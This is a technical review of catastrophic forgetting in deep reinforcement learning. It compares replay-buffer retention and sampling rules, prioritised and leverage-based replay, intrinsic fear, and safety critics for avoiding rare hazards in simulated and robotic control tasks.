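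The likely reason is that lessons from one state apply better to others in the pendulum task than in the magnet task. The pendulum is symmetrical, so a network can use much of what it learns about one direction for the other. The magnets' effects change sharply along the track. By the paper's force equation, a magnet exerts no sideways force on a ball directly above it and pulls hardest when the ball is about 6 mm to either side. At 25 mm, the distance to the next magnet, the pull is about one-thirteenth as strong. The pull also reverses direction as the ball passes over the magnet, so a current that speeds the ball towards its target on one side slows it on the other.

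An approximation can become less accurate when it has to cover a wider range. For example, a straight line can follow the curve y = x² between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 with an error of at most 0.005. If the line has to cover the range from 0 to 2, even the best one is off by up to 0.5. A controller that operates only near x = 1 does better with the line fitted to the narrow range.

More parameters should reduce this problem, so de Bruin and colleagues repeated the ball task with networks more than 40 times as large. The large networks made better use of the full history than the small ones. But both sizes performed better with recent data than with the full history, so a shortage of parameters can't be the whole explanation. Another likely factor is that many of the updates in full-history training are for states far from the ball's path and do little to improve the network's accuracy on the path.

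All these scores come from the ball's usual starting point. In his doctoral thesis, *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, de Bruin (2020) varied how much exploration remained at the end of training and tested the controllers from a wider set of starting states. When exploration shrank too far, the pendulum controller got worse over time even from its usual start. The ball controller also lost competence away from its usual path, but its scores fell only in the tests from the wider set.

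Performance from the usual start can also suffer if the data become narrow enough. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, used a three-magnet version of the ball task, a buffer of only ten episodes, and noise that kept decaying exponentially. From about episode 1,500, the controller got worse from the usual start as well as from new ones. When the buffer contained only random states and actions, the controller did somewhat better from new starts but much worse from the usual one. An even mix of random and real transitions gave significantly better final results on both tests than either kind alone.

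The advantage of recent data on the ball task therefore depends on buffer size and exploration. Recent data worked best when the buffer held 50 episodes and some exploration continued. Even then, the advantage applied to the states the controller usually visited, so a developer who needs competence in other states can't choose a buffer by the ordinary score alone.

### Which transitions to keep

Once a buffer is full, it needs a rule for what to discard. The table summarises the rules that de Bruin and colleagues compared in 2016 and 2018.

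| Rule | What it discards | Where it worked well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (first in, first out) | The oldest transition | Ball task at 50 decisions a second | Loses early exploration |
| Reservoir | Transitions at random, so that all those seen so far are equally likely to remain | Pendulum; both tasks at higher decision rates | Works badly if the buffer is too small |
| Surprise | Mostly transitions with small temporal-difference errors | Six robot simulations without noise | Discards what the agent has learned well; favours noisy data |
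| Exploration strength | Mostly transitions with little exploration noise | Both tasks at higher decision rates | Can slow learning and limit the best score |
| Coverage | Transitions from the most crowded part of the state-action space | Ball task with shrinking exploration | Expensive to calculate |
| Keep everything | Nothing | Pendulum; both tasks at higher decision rates | Needs much memory; less accurate on the ball task at 50 decisions a second |

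A reservoir keeps a fixed-size random sample of the agent's whole history. According to *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (2025), after the agent has seen n transitions, a reservoir of size N contains any given one with probability N/n. At episode 390, the pendulum agent has seen 78,000 transitions, 20,000 of them from the first 100 episodes. Those early transitions would make up about 26% of a reservoir but none of a first-in-first-out buffer. With the same capacity of 10,000 transitions, the reservoir did as well on the pendulum as keeping everything.

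This protects states that used to be common, but states that were always rare stay just as rare in the reservoir. The coverage rule is more likely to keep them because it discards transitions from crowded regions first. However, it needs a sensible measure of distance between states, and calculating the density around every transition is impractical for large problems.

In the 2016 experiments, the agent had one buffer managed by the coverage rule and another that kept recent transitions. It drew a quarter of its training data from the coverage buffer and the rest from the recent one. This worked better than a single recent buffer of the same total size, both from the usual start and from new ones. A buffer based on surprise, measured by the critic's prediction error, did worse than either. This rule discards transitions the critic predicts well, so it loses data about regions the agent has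 mastered. If the critic later gets worse in those regions, the data needed to correct it are gone.

The surprise-based rule nevertheless gave the best or nearly the best peak scores in six simulated robot tasks, where exploration stayed constant and the sensors had no noise. There, new data keep arriving from a wide range of states, and large errors mostly come from what the agent has yet to learn. The differences between rules were modest, and the researchers could do only a few runs. On all six tasks, though, at least one smaller buffer did better than one that kept everything.

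Increasing the ball controller's rate from 50 to 200 decisions a second turned first-in-first-out from the best rule into the worst. Each action has less effect when it lasts only five milliseconds, so the critic distinguishes good actions from bad ones less reliably. Varied actions then become more valuable, but the controller produces fewer of them as exploration shrinks.

The simplest way to protect early data is never to overwrite it. De Bruin tried this on a real robot arm with two joints, using a buffer that held six episodes. Two training runs kept the latest six, and two kept the first three and the latest three. After 40 episodes, both controllers trained with the early data could follow a moving target position, while the other two failed completely. Four runs are too few to say how often this would happen, but the result matches the simulations. The same group had already stressed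 the value of "negative experiences", meaning data from behaviour far from a good policy, in *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2015).

In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) compared similar rules on a simulated car that learned to cross five kinds of road junction in turn. The forgetting was exogenous because they changed the task. The car forgot earlier junctions when it trained on only the latest 1,000 transitions. Adding a long-term memory prevented this if the memory used a reservoir or the coverage rule, but not if it kept the most surprising or the most rewarding transitions.

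The reservoir performed slightly better when every junction received equal training. Isele and Cosgun then trained the car on 2,000 transitions from right turns, followed by 25,000 from a six-lane crossing. Right turns would fill only about 7% of a reservoir after this training. The coverage rule stored more of them and preserved the skill better, with no loss of performance on the crossing. This unequal training is closer to the problem of rare hazards, where the brief experience is often the important one.

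In their 2018 paper, De Bruin and colleagues recommend keeping every transition at first, because this usually makes learning more stable. If the score levels off early, a smaller buffer may be better, and a reasonable first size is the number of steps the agent took to reach 90% of its final score. For the ball task this was 84,000 transitions, but 42,000 worked better in further tests. They advise particular care with first-in-first-out buffers when exploration decreases, or when different behaviours earn similar returns, as on the pendulum. Their rule for choosing a size relies on the ordinary score, which can miss poor performance in rare states.

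### Large buffers and stranded transitions

*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) reports that most agents still use a first-in-first-out buffer of a million transitions. It also found that when a buffer keeps only a scattered sample of old data, the value of a stored transition's next state can drift if the buffer has discarded all transitions that start from that state. The target that depends on that value then drifts too. In a test on a simulated ball game, a network first trained on the full data diverged when it was then trained on isolated transitions.

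Panahi and colleagues instead store transitions that each span several steps and start where the previous one ended, so every value used as a target is also trained. With 10 to 50 times less storage, this method matched a large buffer on the ball game and on 12 Atari games, and it did better than a reservoir of single transitions. Storing only the moment of danger may therefore not be enough. A crash that ends the episode has a fixed target, its reward, because no next state follows. But the targets for the steps before the crash depend on later values, so a buffer should keep those steps as a connected sequence.

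*ARROW* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment from two buffers of equal size, one holding the latest data and the other a long-term reservoir of short sequences. The agent draws on both buffers for every training batch, an approach similar to the one de Bruin and colleagues used in 2016.

In a large study of simulated humanoid robots, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026) found that shrinking the buffer from a million transitions to about the 300,000 most recent improved their measure of learning speed by 4.6%. Keeping the million and drawing newer transitions gradually more often improved it by 12.9%, although the average age of the training data was the same. A third method, also with the same average age, concentrated more heavily on a recent window and did 41.4% worse than uniform replay from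 the million.

Recent data help, but the spread of ages among the stored transitions also matters. The advantage of recent data largely disappeared when the agents trained many times on each transition. These experiments measured reward on the tasks the agents were training for, so they don't show which buffer best preserves competence in states the agents seldom visit.

### When exploration ends

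Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, did test agents from unfamiliar states. Their agents learned to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms, training on 40 combinations of room layout, goal, starting place and starting direction. In one set of tests, the layouts and goals stayed the same but the agent started somewhere different, so it could have reached every test state during training. In another set, the layouts changed too.

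The agents' rate of random actions fell from 100% to 1%. In the first experiment, the buffer was large enough to keep everything, and the researchers varied the length of this decline from 50,000 to 500,000 steps. A slower decline hardly affected the training score, but it produced policies that were optimal in a larger share of the reachable states and did better in both sets of tests. The results are averages over 100 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

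The researchers then trained agents for a million steps, with exploration falling over the first 500,000. With ordinary replay, test performance began to decline once exploration reached its minimum. A second group of agents drew training data uniformly over the different state-action pairs in the buffer, so a pair that occurred once was as likely to be drawn as one that occurred thousands of times. Their test performance kept rising, and they finished ahead of the ordinary agents on every measure except the training score, the same trade-off as in the ball task.

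This shows that keeping old data is not enough if the agent rarely trains on them. Suppose a buffer holds 500,000 varied transitions and never discards any. After the agent adds 500,000 narrow ones, the varied data make up half of each batch, and once it has added 4.5 million in total, they make up a tenth. Uniform replay over state-action pairs stops this dilution, but it requires the agent to recognise when two transitions involve the same state, which is easy in a small grid and much harder with camera images.

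Weltevrede and colleagues also looked for the part of the network responsible for the benefit of varied data. They froze the early layers of trained agents, replaced the later ones, and trained the new layers only on narrow data from a good policy. When the frozen part included the first fully connected layer, which combines information from the whole grid, the agents quickly regained both their training score and their test performance. Agents whose original data had been more varied still did better on the tests. When less of the network was frozen, the agents did not recover quickly. In this small environment, narrow data did little damage as long as training could not change the layers that had learned from varied data.

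## Replaying unusual transitions more often: a gridworld and a robot arm

Weltevrede and colleagues could replay every state-action pair equally often because their small grid made it easy to tell when two transitions came from the same state. Saxena and Scheinker's method doesn't need to match states. They measure how far each stored transition lies from the bulk of the buffer and replay the distant ones more often. They calculate this distance from the recorded numbers alone, so nobody has to label the rare cases, and errors in the agent's value estimates can't distort it.

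### Scoring a transition by its distance from the rest

With a single feature x, such as a joint angle, the score is the squared distance from the buffer's mean, in units of the buffer's spread:

score = ((x − mean) / standard deviation)²

If the angle averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, a transition at 22 degrees scores 0.16 and one at 45 degrees scores 25. The average score over the buffer is always 1. With several features, the score becomes (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ), where x lists the transition's features, μ lists their means, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Dividing the score by one less than the number of transitions gives what statisticians call leverage. This scales every score equally, so it doesn't affect the sampling.

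The score favors rare cases less when it includes features that carry no information about them. In one of Saxena and Scheinker's simulated buffers, scoring by the one informative direction multiplied the rare group's share of draws by 32.8, while scoring by all 20 directions multiplied it by only 2.6.

At first they chose the directions in which the data varied most. This failed when they stored the action as four yes-or-no columns. After rescaling, every ordinary feature has a variance of 1, but correlations among the four action columns create three directions with a variance of 4/3. They therefore chose these three directions first, although the action did not indicate whether a state was rare.

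The final rule picks the feature with the heaviest tails (the most values far from the mean), as measured by excess kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the standardised feature, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and negative for a uniform one. A fraction ε of the data lying z standard deviations from the mean adds about εz⁴, so one per cent of the data at four standard deviations adds about 2.6.

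The agent then draws transition i with probability

p_i = (1 − β) / N + β × score_i / (sum of all scores)

where N is the number of stored transitions. With β = 0.5, half of each batch on average comes from uniform sampling, which keeps the common region in training.

### How large the rare share can get

Suppose the buffer holds a common group with spread s_A and a rare group with spread s_B, whose centres are a distance Δ apart along the scored feature. The rare group makes up a fraction ε of the data. If the agent draws by score alone, the rare group's share of the draws is

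share = ε (s_B² + (1 − ε)² Δ²) / ((1 − ε) s_A² + ε s_B² + ε (1 − ε) Δ²)

The numerator is the rare group's contribution to the buffer's variance, and the denominator is the whole variance. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 5 and both spreads equal to 1, the numerator is 0.01 × (1 + 0.9801 × 25) = 0.255 and the denominator is 1.2475, so the share is 20.4%. With β = 0.5, the rare group makes up 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20.4%, or about 10.7%, of a batch.

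The table repeats the calculation for other separations and for data a hundred times rarer.

| Separation (standard deviations) | Rare share of batch, 1% rare data | Rare share of batch, 0.01% rare data | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 5 | 10.7% | 0.13% | 13.5 |
| 10 | 25.4% | 0.50% | 51 |
| 20 | 40.1% | 1.9% | 201 |

The multiple has a ceiling because a transition's score depends on where it lies and hardly at all on how many others lie there. At five standard deviations, a rare transition scores about 26 times as much as a typical common one, whether the buffer holds a thousand like it or only one. With β = 0.5 and equal spreads, the ceiling is 1 + Δ²/2. As an event becomes rarer, the multiple approaches this ceiling but never exceeds it, so the event's share of the batch still shrinks almost in proportion to its frequency.

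A hazard that looks like routine operation therefore gains little, although such hazards may be the most exposed to interference.

### Two rooms and a corridor

Saxena and Scheinker first tested the method in a gridworld with a main room of 144 cells, a corridor of four and an annex of 64. The goal is in the main room. The agent loses one point per step, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. To escape the annex, the agent has to learn a route through the corridor, and it can't learn that route from data collected in the main room.

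The agent learned from a fixed log of 40,000 transitions, with about 275 per cell in the main room and about 12 per cell in the corridor and annex. By those counts, the rare region holds 2% of the data, although the paper reports 5%. The horizontal coordinate had a heavier tail than the vertical one, with an excess kurtosis of 1.87 against −1.19, so the rule selected the right feature without labels.

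The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the exact value of every action and measure the network's errors directly. They also started the trained policy in every cell and counted how often it reached the goal within 100 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The "top tenth" versions use the score only to find the most unusual 10% of transitions and then draw evenly from those.

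| Sampling method | Success from the rare region | Value error, rare region | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88.2% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| By prediction error | 88.8% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Leverage, β = 0.5 | 94.1% | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Leverage, β = 0.75 | 92.8% | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| Top tenth, β = 0.5 | 97.8% | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Top tenth, β = 0.75 | 98.9% | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Half of each batch from the rare region, using labels | 98.7% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

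The best version cut failures from 11.8% to 1.1%, about as low as with labels. Sampling evenly probably worked better than weighting by squared distance because the weighting leads to more replay of the far end of the annex, where scores are several times higher than in the corridor that every escape route uses.

In the main room, however, the best version's value error was almost three times that of uniform sampling. The agents still reached the goal from there, but the same loss of accuracy could matter on a task where good and bad actions differ less in value.

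Replaying a transition also adds no new information about the environment. If a cell has 12 transitions spread evenly over four actions, each action has three, and a single slip among those three makes a 10% risk look like 33%. In *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) analysed the benefits and drawbacks of replay for agents that keep their values in a table. They considered two areas joined by a rarely used passage, like the room and the annex. Learning from live experience alone can leave some values far from correct even after a long run, and replaying the stored data afterwards can correct them. But heavy replay also slows convergence, because the frequencies in a buffer differ from the true ones.

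### When no single moment looks unusual

In the second test, a simulated three-joint arm pushes a disk to a goal past a fixed obstacle. The log contains 950 episodes in which a straight push works and 35 in which the arm has to push the disk around the obstacle. These 35 episodes make up 6.9% of the transitions. The learner is TD3+BC, an offline method that improves on the logged behaviour while staying close to it.

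The researchers drew the disk's starting point and the goal from the same ring around the obstacle, so no position is unusual by itself. A detour is rare only because of where the goal lies relative to the disk and the obstacle, and that relation lasts for tens of steps. The tail rule instead picked extreme joint angles, which occur in episodes with and without detours. Scoring single transitions raised the detours' share of a batch to 10–13%, but success on detours stayed between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with 0.49 under uniform sampling. The most aggressive version had the lowest success rate, so replaying unusual but irrelevant transitions may do harm.

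Many hazards appear only in how readings change over time. A pressure reading and a valve setting may each be normal, but pressure that keeps rising for a minute after the valve opens is a warning. A score computed from one moment at a time can't detect this.

Saxena and Scheinker therefore cut each episode into windows of 24 transitions and described each window by five numbers: the goal's two coordinates, the two coordinates of its offset from the disk's average position, and the distance between them. They drew half of each batch from the most unusual tenth of windows. Detours made up about 37% of the transitions in those windows, so the share of detours in a batch rose to 22%. The success rate on detours rose to 0.69, compared with 0.74 when they used labels to fill half of each batch with detours. Straight pushes still succeeded every time.

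Although the windows were unlabelled, someone had to decide to describe them relative to the goal, which required some idea of what would make a case rare. A developer may not have that idea for an unforeseen hazard.

In both tests, the agent trained on a fixed log without acting. The results show that a network learns rare cases better when it trains on them more often, but not that leverage replay preserves a skill during online training, because no agent first learned the rare skill and then stopped producing data about it.

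The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen online. As a policy settles, its routine states bunch together, so the same rare state stands out more. If the common and rare spreads both halve, a separation of 5 becomes 10 and the ceiling rises from 13.5 to 51. But the rare data also dwindle. If their share of the buffer falls from 1% to 0.01%, they make up only 0.5% of each batch even at a separation of 10, and once the buffer has discarded them all, no sampling rule can replay them. *Frugal Actor-Critic* (Singh and Saha, 2024) makes storage selective too, keeping a transition only if its combination of state and reward is scarce in the buffer.

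### Replaying the largest errors

The best-known alternative to uniform replay ranks transitions by how badly the agent predicted them. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw transition i with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α, summed over all stored transitions k

where p_i is the size of the temporal-difference error plus a small constant. Setting α = 0 gives uniform sampling, and larger values favour large errors more strongly. On 49 Atari games, this raised the score on 41 and lifted the median from 48% to 106% of human performance.

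Errors should stay large in states the agent has seldom practised, so this rule should sample those states more often. In a small supervised experiment that supports the idea, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten digits in a handwriting dataset. On a balanced test, a network trained with prioritised sampling did almost as well as one that gave the scarce digits a hundred times the weight.

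Forgetting is harder to detect with this rule because, to save computation, the agent recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. If the agent has learned a rare state well, the stored error is small. Interference can then ruin the estimate without changing the stored error, so the transition keeps its low priority and the agent may not replay it before the buffer discards it. A leverage score doesn't fall when the agent masters a state, so the agent keeps practicing that state.

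Noise causes a different problem. If an outcome is random, the prediction error never disappears, however accurate the estimated average is. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, tested this with five options that paid the same on average but varied by different amounts. Prioritised replay kept returning to the noisiest options and neglected the steadiest. Their remedy estimates two quantities: E, the uncertainty that more training could remove, and A, the noise that would remain. The priority is

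½ log(1 + E/A)

With E = 1, a transition gets a priority of 1.20 if A = 0.1 and 0.11 if A = 4. Priorities set this way led to a higher median score across 57 Atari games than error-based priorities did. The drawback for safety is that a hazard that only sometimes ends badly is itself noisy, so it would get a lower priority.

Prioritised replay has a mixed record outside Atari. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, found no consistent advantage over uniform replay when neural networks controlled simple systems. In one task, which bears more directly on rare hazards, the agent walks near a cliff and receives a large penalty if it falls. Over 100 runs, agents with uniform replay sometimes collapsed even late in training, and agents with ordinary prioritised replay did so somewhat less. The most stable agents prioritised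 transitions by a learned estimate of the average error, which smooths out noise. The researchers didn't test whether the collapses came from forgetting.

### Why full correction cancels the rebalancing

Schaul and colleagues worried that unequal sampling would change the values an agent learns, so they multiply each update by a weight,

w_i = (1 / (N P(i)))^b

where b sets the strength of the correction. With b = 1, a transition's average influence is its chance of selection times its weight, P(i) × 1/(N P(i)) = 1/N. Every transition then has the same influence as under uniform sampling. In the earlier example, rare transitions would fill 10.7% of the batch but still carry only 1% of the weight.

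The corrected updates are unbiased in the statistical sense that they match the frequencies in the buffer, but those frequencies are why rare states get so little training. Saxena and Scheinker found that full correction made their method perform like uniform sampling, so they left the correction out. Schaul and colleagues increase b gradually until it reaches 1 at the end of training, so the correction becomes complete just as the policy settles and its data become least varied.

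Whether an agent can safely omit the correction depends on how it sets the priorities. Suppose an action in some state gives a reward of 0 nine times out of ten and −10 the tenth time, so its true value is −1. If the score depends only on the state, the agent replays all ten records more often by the same factor, and their average stays at −1. If the score depends on prediction error, the agent replays the bad outcome more often than the others. With α = 1, no correction and a squared-error loss, its estimate settles at −2.5. If the rare outcome were +10 instead, the estimate would settle at +2.5, so the agent would exaggerate rare gains as much as rare losses. Saxena and Scheinker leave the reward out of their score to avoid favouring particular outcomes.

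In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved that prioritised replay with a squared error has the same average effect as uniform replay with the error raised to the power 2 + α − αb. Unless b = 1, that power exceeds 2, which pulls estimates towards outliers. On simulated robots, uniform sampling with a suitable loss worked as well as their corrected version of prioritised replay, but on Atari prioritised sampling still helped.

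### Replaying the worst outcomes on purpose

*Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) uses the same distortion to make an agent cautious. The agent replays actions more often if their rewards vary widely, and it strongly favours each action's worst outcomes.

In one gridworld, some moves on the shortest path earn 100 points with probability 0.6 and lose 100 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 20. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes them. If half the updates for such a move come from replay, and the replayed outcome is always the loss, the learned average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40, and the move looks bad. The cautious agent, which replays unusual transitions more often, took a longer route that avoided these gambles. In a second gridworld, where moves sometimes slip, it walked farther from the edge of a cliff.

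The resulting values are deliberately inaccurate, so they can't be read as forecasts, and the agent gives up some expected return. Too much pessimism can even be dangerous. Szlak and Shamir also tried an older method that gives bad surprises more weight than good ones. At some settings, its agents jumped off the cliff immediately, presumably because a quick end looked better than a long walk with many expected losses.

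Their agent stored its values in a table, so it had no interference. With a network, interference could raise the value of an action that always loses 100 points. The rule would not correct that value, because the action has no variance and so the agent would never replay it.

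## Agents that forget a catastrophe and repeat it

Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) studied neural-network agents that learned to avoid a fatal mistake, forgot what they had learned, made the mistake again and then relearned to avoid it. The cycle showed no sign of ending in the agents described in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*.

### Adventure Seeker

Their test environment, Adventure Seeker, is a hill that rises to the right. The state is the player's position, a number s between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. At each step the agent moves the player left or right by 0.01, and the environment adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward equals s, so it increases as the player climbs. If the player goes above 1 or below 0, it falls off, the episode ends and no more reward follows.

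A simple rule solves the task: go left above some threshold near the top, and go right below it. Deep Q-networks with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly found a nearly optimal version of this rule. As training continued, however, they kept switching between it and a policy that always moved right. The number of deaths per step leveled off, and more training did not reduce it. This happened with and without a replay buffer.

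Lipton and colleagues attribute the repeated falls to a shift in the agent's own data. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent has learned to hover around 0.9. Its return is about 90 from there and about 83 from the middle of the hill, where it has to climb first. A step over the edge is worth at most 1. While the buffer contains falls, the network has to fit this sudden drop in value. Once the agent hovers safely, the falls leave the buffer, and in the remaining data, value rises with height. A network that extends this trend to the top of the hill will rate moving right above moving left all the way to the edge. The agent then climbs and falls. The new falls lower the estimate, and the agent retreats to where it collects no more data on falling. Bursts in adaptive control followed a similar course, because losing control also supplied the data that corrected the controller.

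The same pattern appeared in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns 1 point per step and fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the track. A deep Q-network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failure rate levelled off above zero.

Another possible explanation was that Q-learning can be unstable with neural networks, because it estimates the value of the greedy policy from data that a different policy produced. Lipton and colleagues therefore also trained expected SARSA, a variant that estimates the value of the policy it follows, but this did not solve the problem.

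### Why a larger penalty does not help

Punishing falls more heavily doesn't correct the network once examples of falls have left the training data, because the penalty reaches the network only through those examples. A larger penalty does start the estimate lower, so interference takes longer to raise it to a dangerous level. But it also makes the agent stay further from the edge, which removes the examples sooner.

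In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong and defined a catastrophe as its paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. They set the penalty for a catastrophe higher than the best return the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to stay out of the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

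To find out why, they used a separate program to block an agent's catastrophic moves and counted how often the agent attempted one. They varied whether the agent was still learning, and whether it sampled actions according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
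| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| By probability | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness did not reduce attempts at the catastrophic action while the agent was still learning, and attempts fell only when learning stopped. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the policy's probability of taking that action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

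This is stronger evidence of forgetting than a constant death rate, because it shows that further updates undo what the agent had learned. It doesn't separate the effect of missing data from the churn that any update to a deep network produces, and both probably contribute. This agent trained only on its latest experience, so if an update made the catastrophic move look attractive, nothing corrected the error until the agent tried the move again.

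### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent puts the last k states into a danger store and all the earlier ones into a safe store. The number k is the fear radius. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states count as dangerous. The agent deletes nothing from either store. After every step, the second network trains on a batch that comes half from each store, and learns to output a number d(s) between 0 and 1 that is high for danger states. The Q-network's target then becomes

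y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. If s′ is the catastrophe itself, the target is r − λ.

The second network is much less prone to forgetting than the Q-network. Its labels are fixed, whereas the Q-network's targets change with its own estimates. States enter the stores only when an episode ends, so if the agent stops having catastrophes, both stores stay as they are, and half of every batch still consists of dangerous states.

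The Q-network can still forget, because the penalty applies only to transitions in the replay buffer, and a safe agent's buffer contains few transitions into danger. But if the Q-network's estimates drift and the agent wanders towards the edge, it receives the penalty several steps before it would fall. Training on those steps corrects the estimates, which previously happened only after the agent fell.

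The warning must therefore come early enough for the agent to turn back. In Adventure Seeker a few steps are enough, and Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40. In Cart-Pole a short radius worked only in some runs. In the failed runs, d exceeded 0.5 for exactly the five steps before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, d often took values between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual warning. The researchers then widened the radius to 20, but early Cart-Pole episodes last fewer than 20 steps, so this initially labelled every state as dangerous and training diverged. They therefore raised the fear factor gradually over the first million steps.

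Drawing half of each batch from the danger store also inflates d. If danger states make up 1% of everything stored, d will be 0.5 for a kind of state that precedes a catastrophe 1% of the time. With a fear factor of 40, the agent loses 20 points for entering such a state, in a game where the maximum reward is 1 point per step.

### What the agent can lose by being afraid

A penalty for approaching danger could make an agent too cautious to do its task. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best policy under the modified rewards has a return at most λε below that of the best policy for the original task, where ε is the share of time that the original task's best policy spends in danger states.

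Let R be the average reward per step of the best policy for the original task. In the modified task, this policy receives a penalty of at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so it still earns at least R − λε. The best policy for the modified task must earn at least as much there. Removing the penalties cannot lower its reward, so it also earns at least R − λε in the original task.

The bound assumes that d is zero outside the danger zone, that a good policy rarely needs to enter the zone, and that training finds the best policy for the modified task. With a fear factor of 40, the bound is informative only if ε is tiny. At ε = 0.01 the possible loss is 0.4 per step out of a maximum of 1, and at ε = 0.0001 it is 0.004. The theorem limits the loss of reward but not the number of catastrophes. An agent whose Q-network keeps forgetting does not keep the best policy, so the proof doesn't cover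 the problem that motivated the method.

### Results, and a puzzle about replay

In results averaged over five runs of Adventure Seeker, no agent with intrinsic fear died after its first 14 attempts. Random exploration therefore cannot explain why ordinary agents kept dying. Agents with intrinsic fear also did far better than ordinary ones in Cart-Pole, where some ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures.

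The results differed in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, where agents with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5 had about as many catastrophes as ordinary agents but earned significantly more reward. They seemed to have fewer catastrophes early in training, then accept more of them later for a higher score. Rewards near danger can outweigh the penalty from a fear factor of 0.5 if they are large enough. Lipton and colleagues ran only three agents per setting, so the details may not be reliable.

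They also tried sampling failures more often from memory, but this did not improve on the ordinary Q-network. That is surprising, because rebalanced replay worked in a gridworld and on a robot arm. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) also reports that oversampling helps. Its agent keeps safe and unsafe samples in separate stores, and drawing more of the unsafe ones eased forgetting.

Several differences could explain this. The gridworld and the robot arm used fixed logs, so a change in the agent's behaviour could not change its data. In Adventure Seeker, the agent responds to each correction by going somewhere else, which shifts the balance between old and new data again. Replaying a fall also teaches the Q-network mainly about the final step. It has to learn about the preceding steps from its own changing estimates, whereas the danger network gets a fixed label for each of the last five or twenty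 states. If the falls came from an ordinary buffer, oversampling could not have recovered those already discarded. Lipton and colleagues give too little detail about this comparison to choose between these explanations.

A newer method, described in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), replaces the second network with a direct comparison to stored unsafe states. The agent receives an extra penalty in any state that resembles one of them. The stored states come from the previous iteration's policy, so if that policy was safe, there may be few of them to compare against.

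Intrinsic fear has several limits. Someone or something must recognise each catastrophe when it happens, and the agent must suffer some before it can learn to avoid them. The method also relies on some states being closer to catastrophe than others, and Lipton and colleagues point out that it may fail if a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. Finally, the agent learns to avoid danger but doesn't learn how to escape it. If a gust of wind pushes it into the danger zone, it has to rely on Q-values that it has hardly trained since it began to avoid the zone, so it can perform as badly there as before.

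### Taking the decision away from the learner

Another approach is to let a separate system override the agent. A safety critic estimates how dangerous an action is, a recovery policy takes control when that estimate is too high, and a shield blocks or alters a dangerous action before it reaches the environment. Even if the task policy forgets to avoid a dangerous action, the agent doesn't carry it out as long as the override works.

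Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a critic to estimate the risk of breaking a safety constraint, such as hitting a wall:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, E is an average over what may happen next, and γ_risk discounts violations further ahead. If γ_risk is 0.9, a certain violation 20 steps away gives a risk of 0.12 and one 5 steps away gives 0.59. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over 11 steps before the violation. It chooses the actions with the lowest risk estimates from the critic, and control returns to the task policy when that policy proposes an acceptable action.

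The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which the researchers collected for the navigation tasks by steering the agent into nearby obstacles. On six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles it was 3 times as high. In a task where the robot has to extract a block without toppling others, performance was much worse without the initial training, while stopping later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. They therefore learned about danger mostly from deliberately collected data, and as few as 1,000 recorded transitions were enough.

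More recent results also support early training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tested an agent that chooses between options, which are actions lasting several steps. On a map with a military zone and a school to avoid, a critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero. When the critic learned during the task, violations were 87% and 83% lower than with the two other methods that solved the task consistently.

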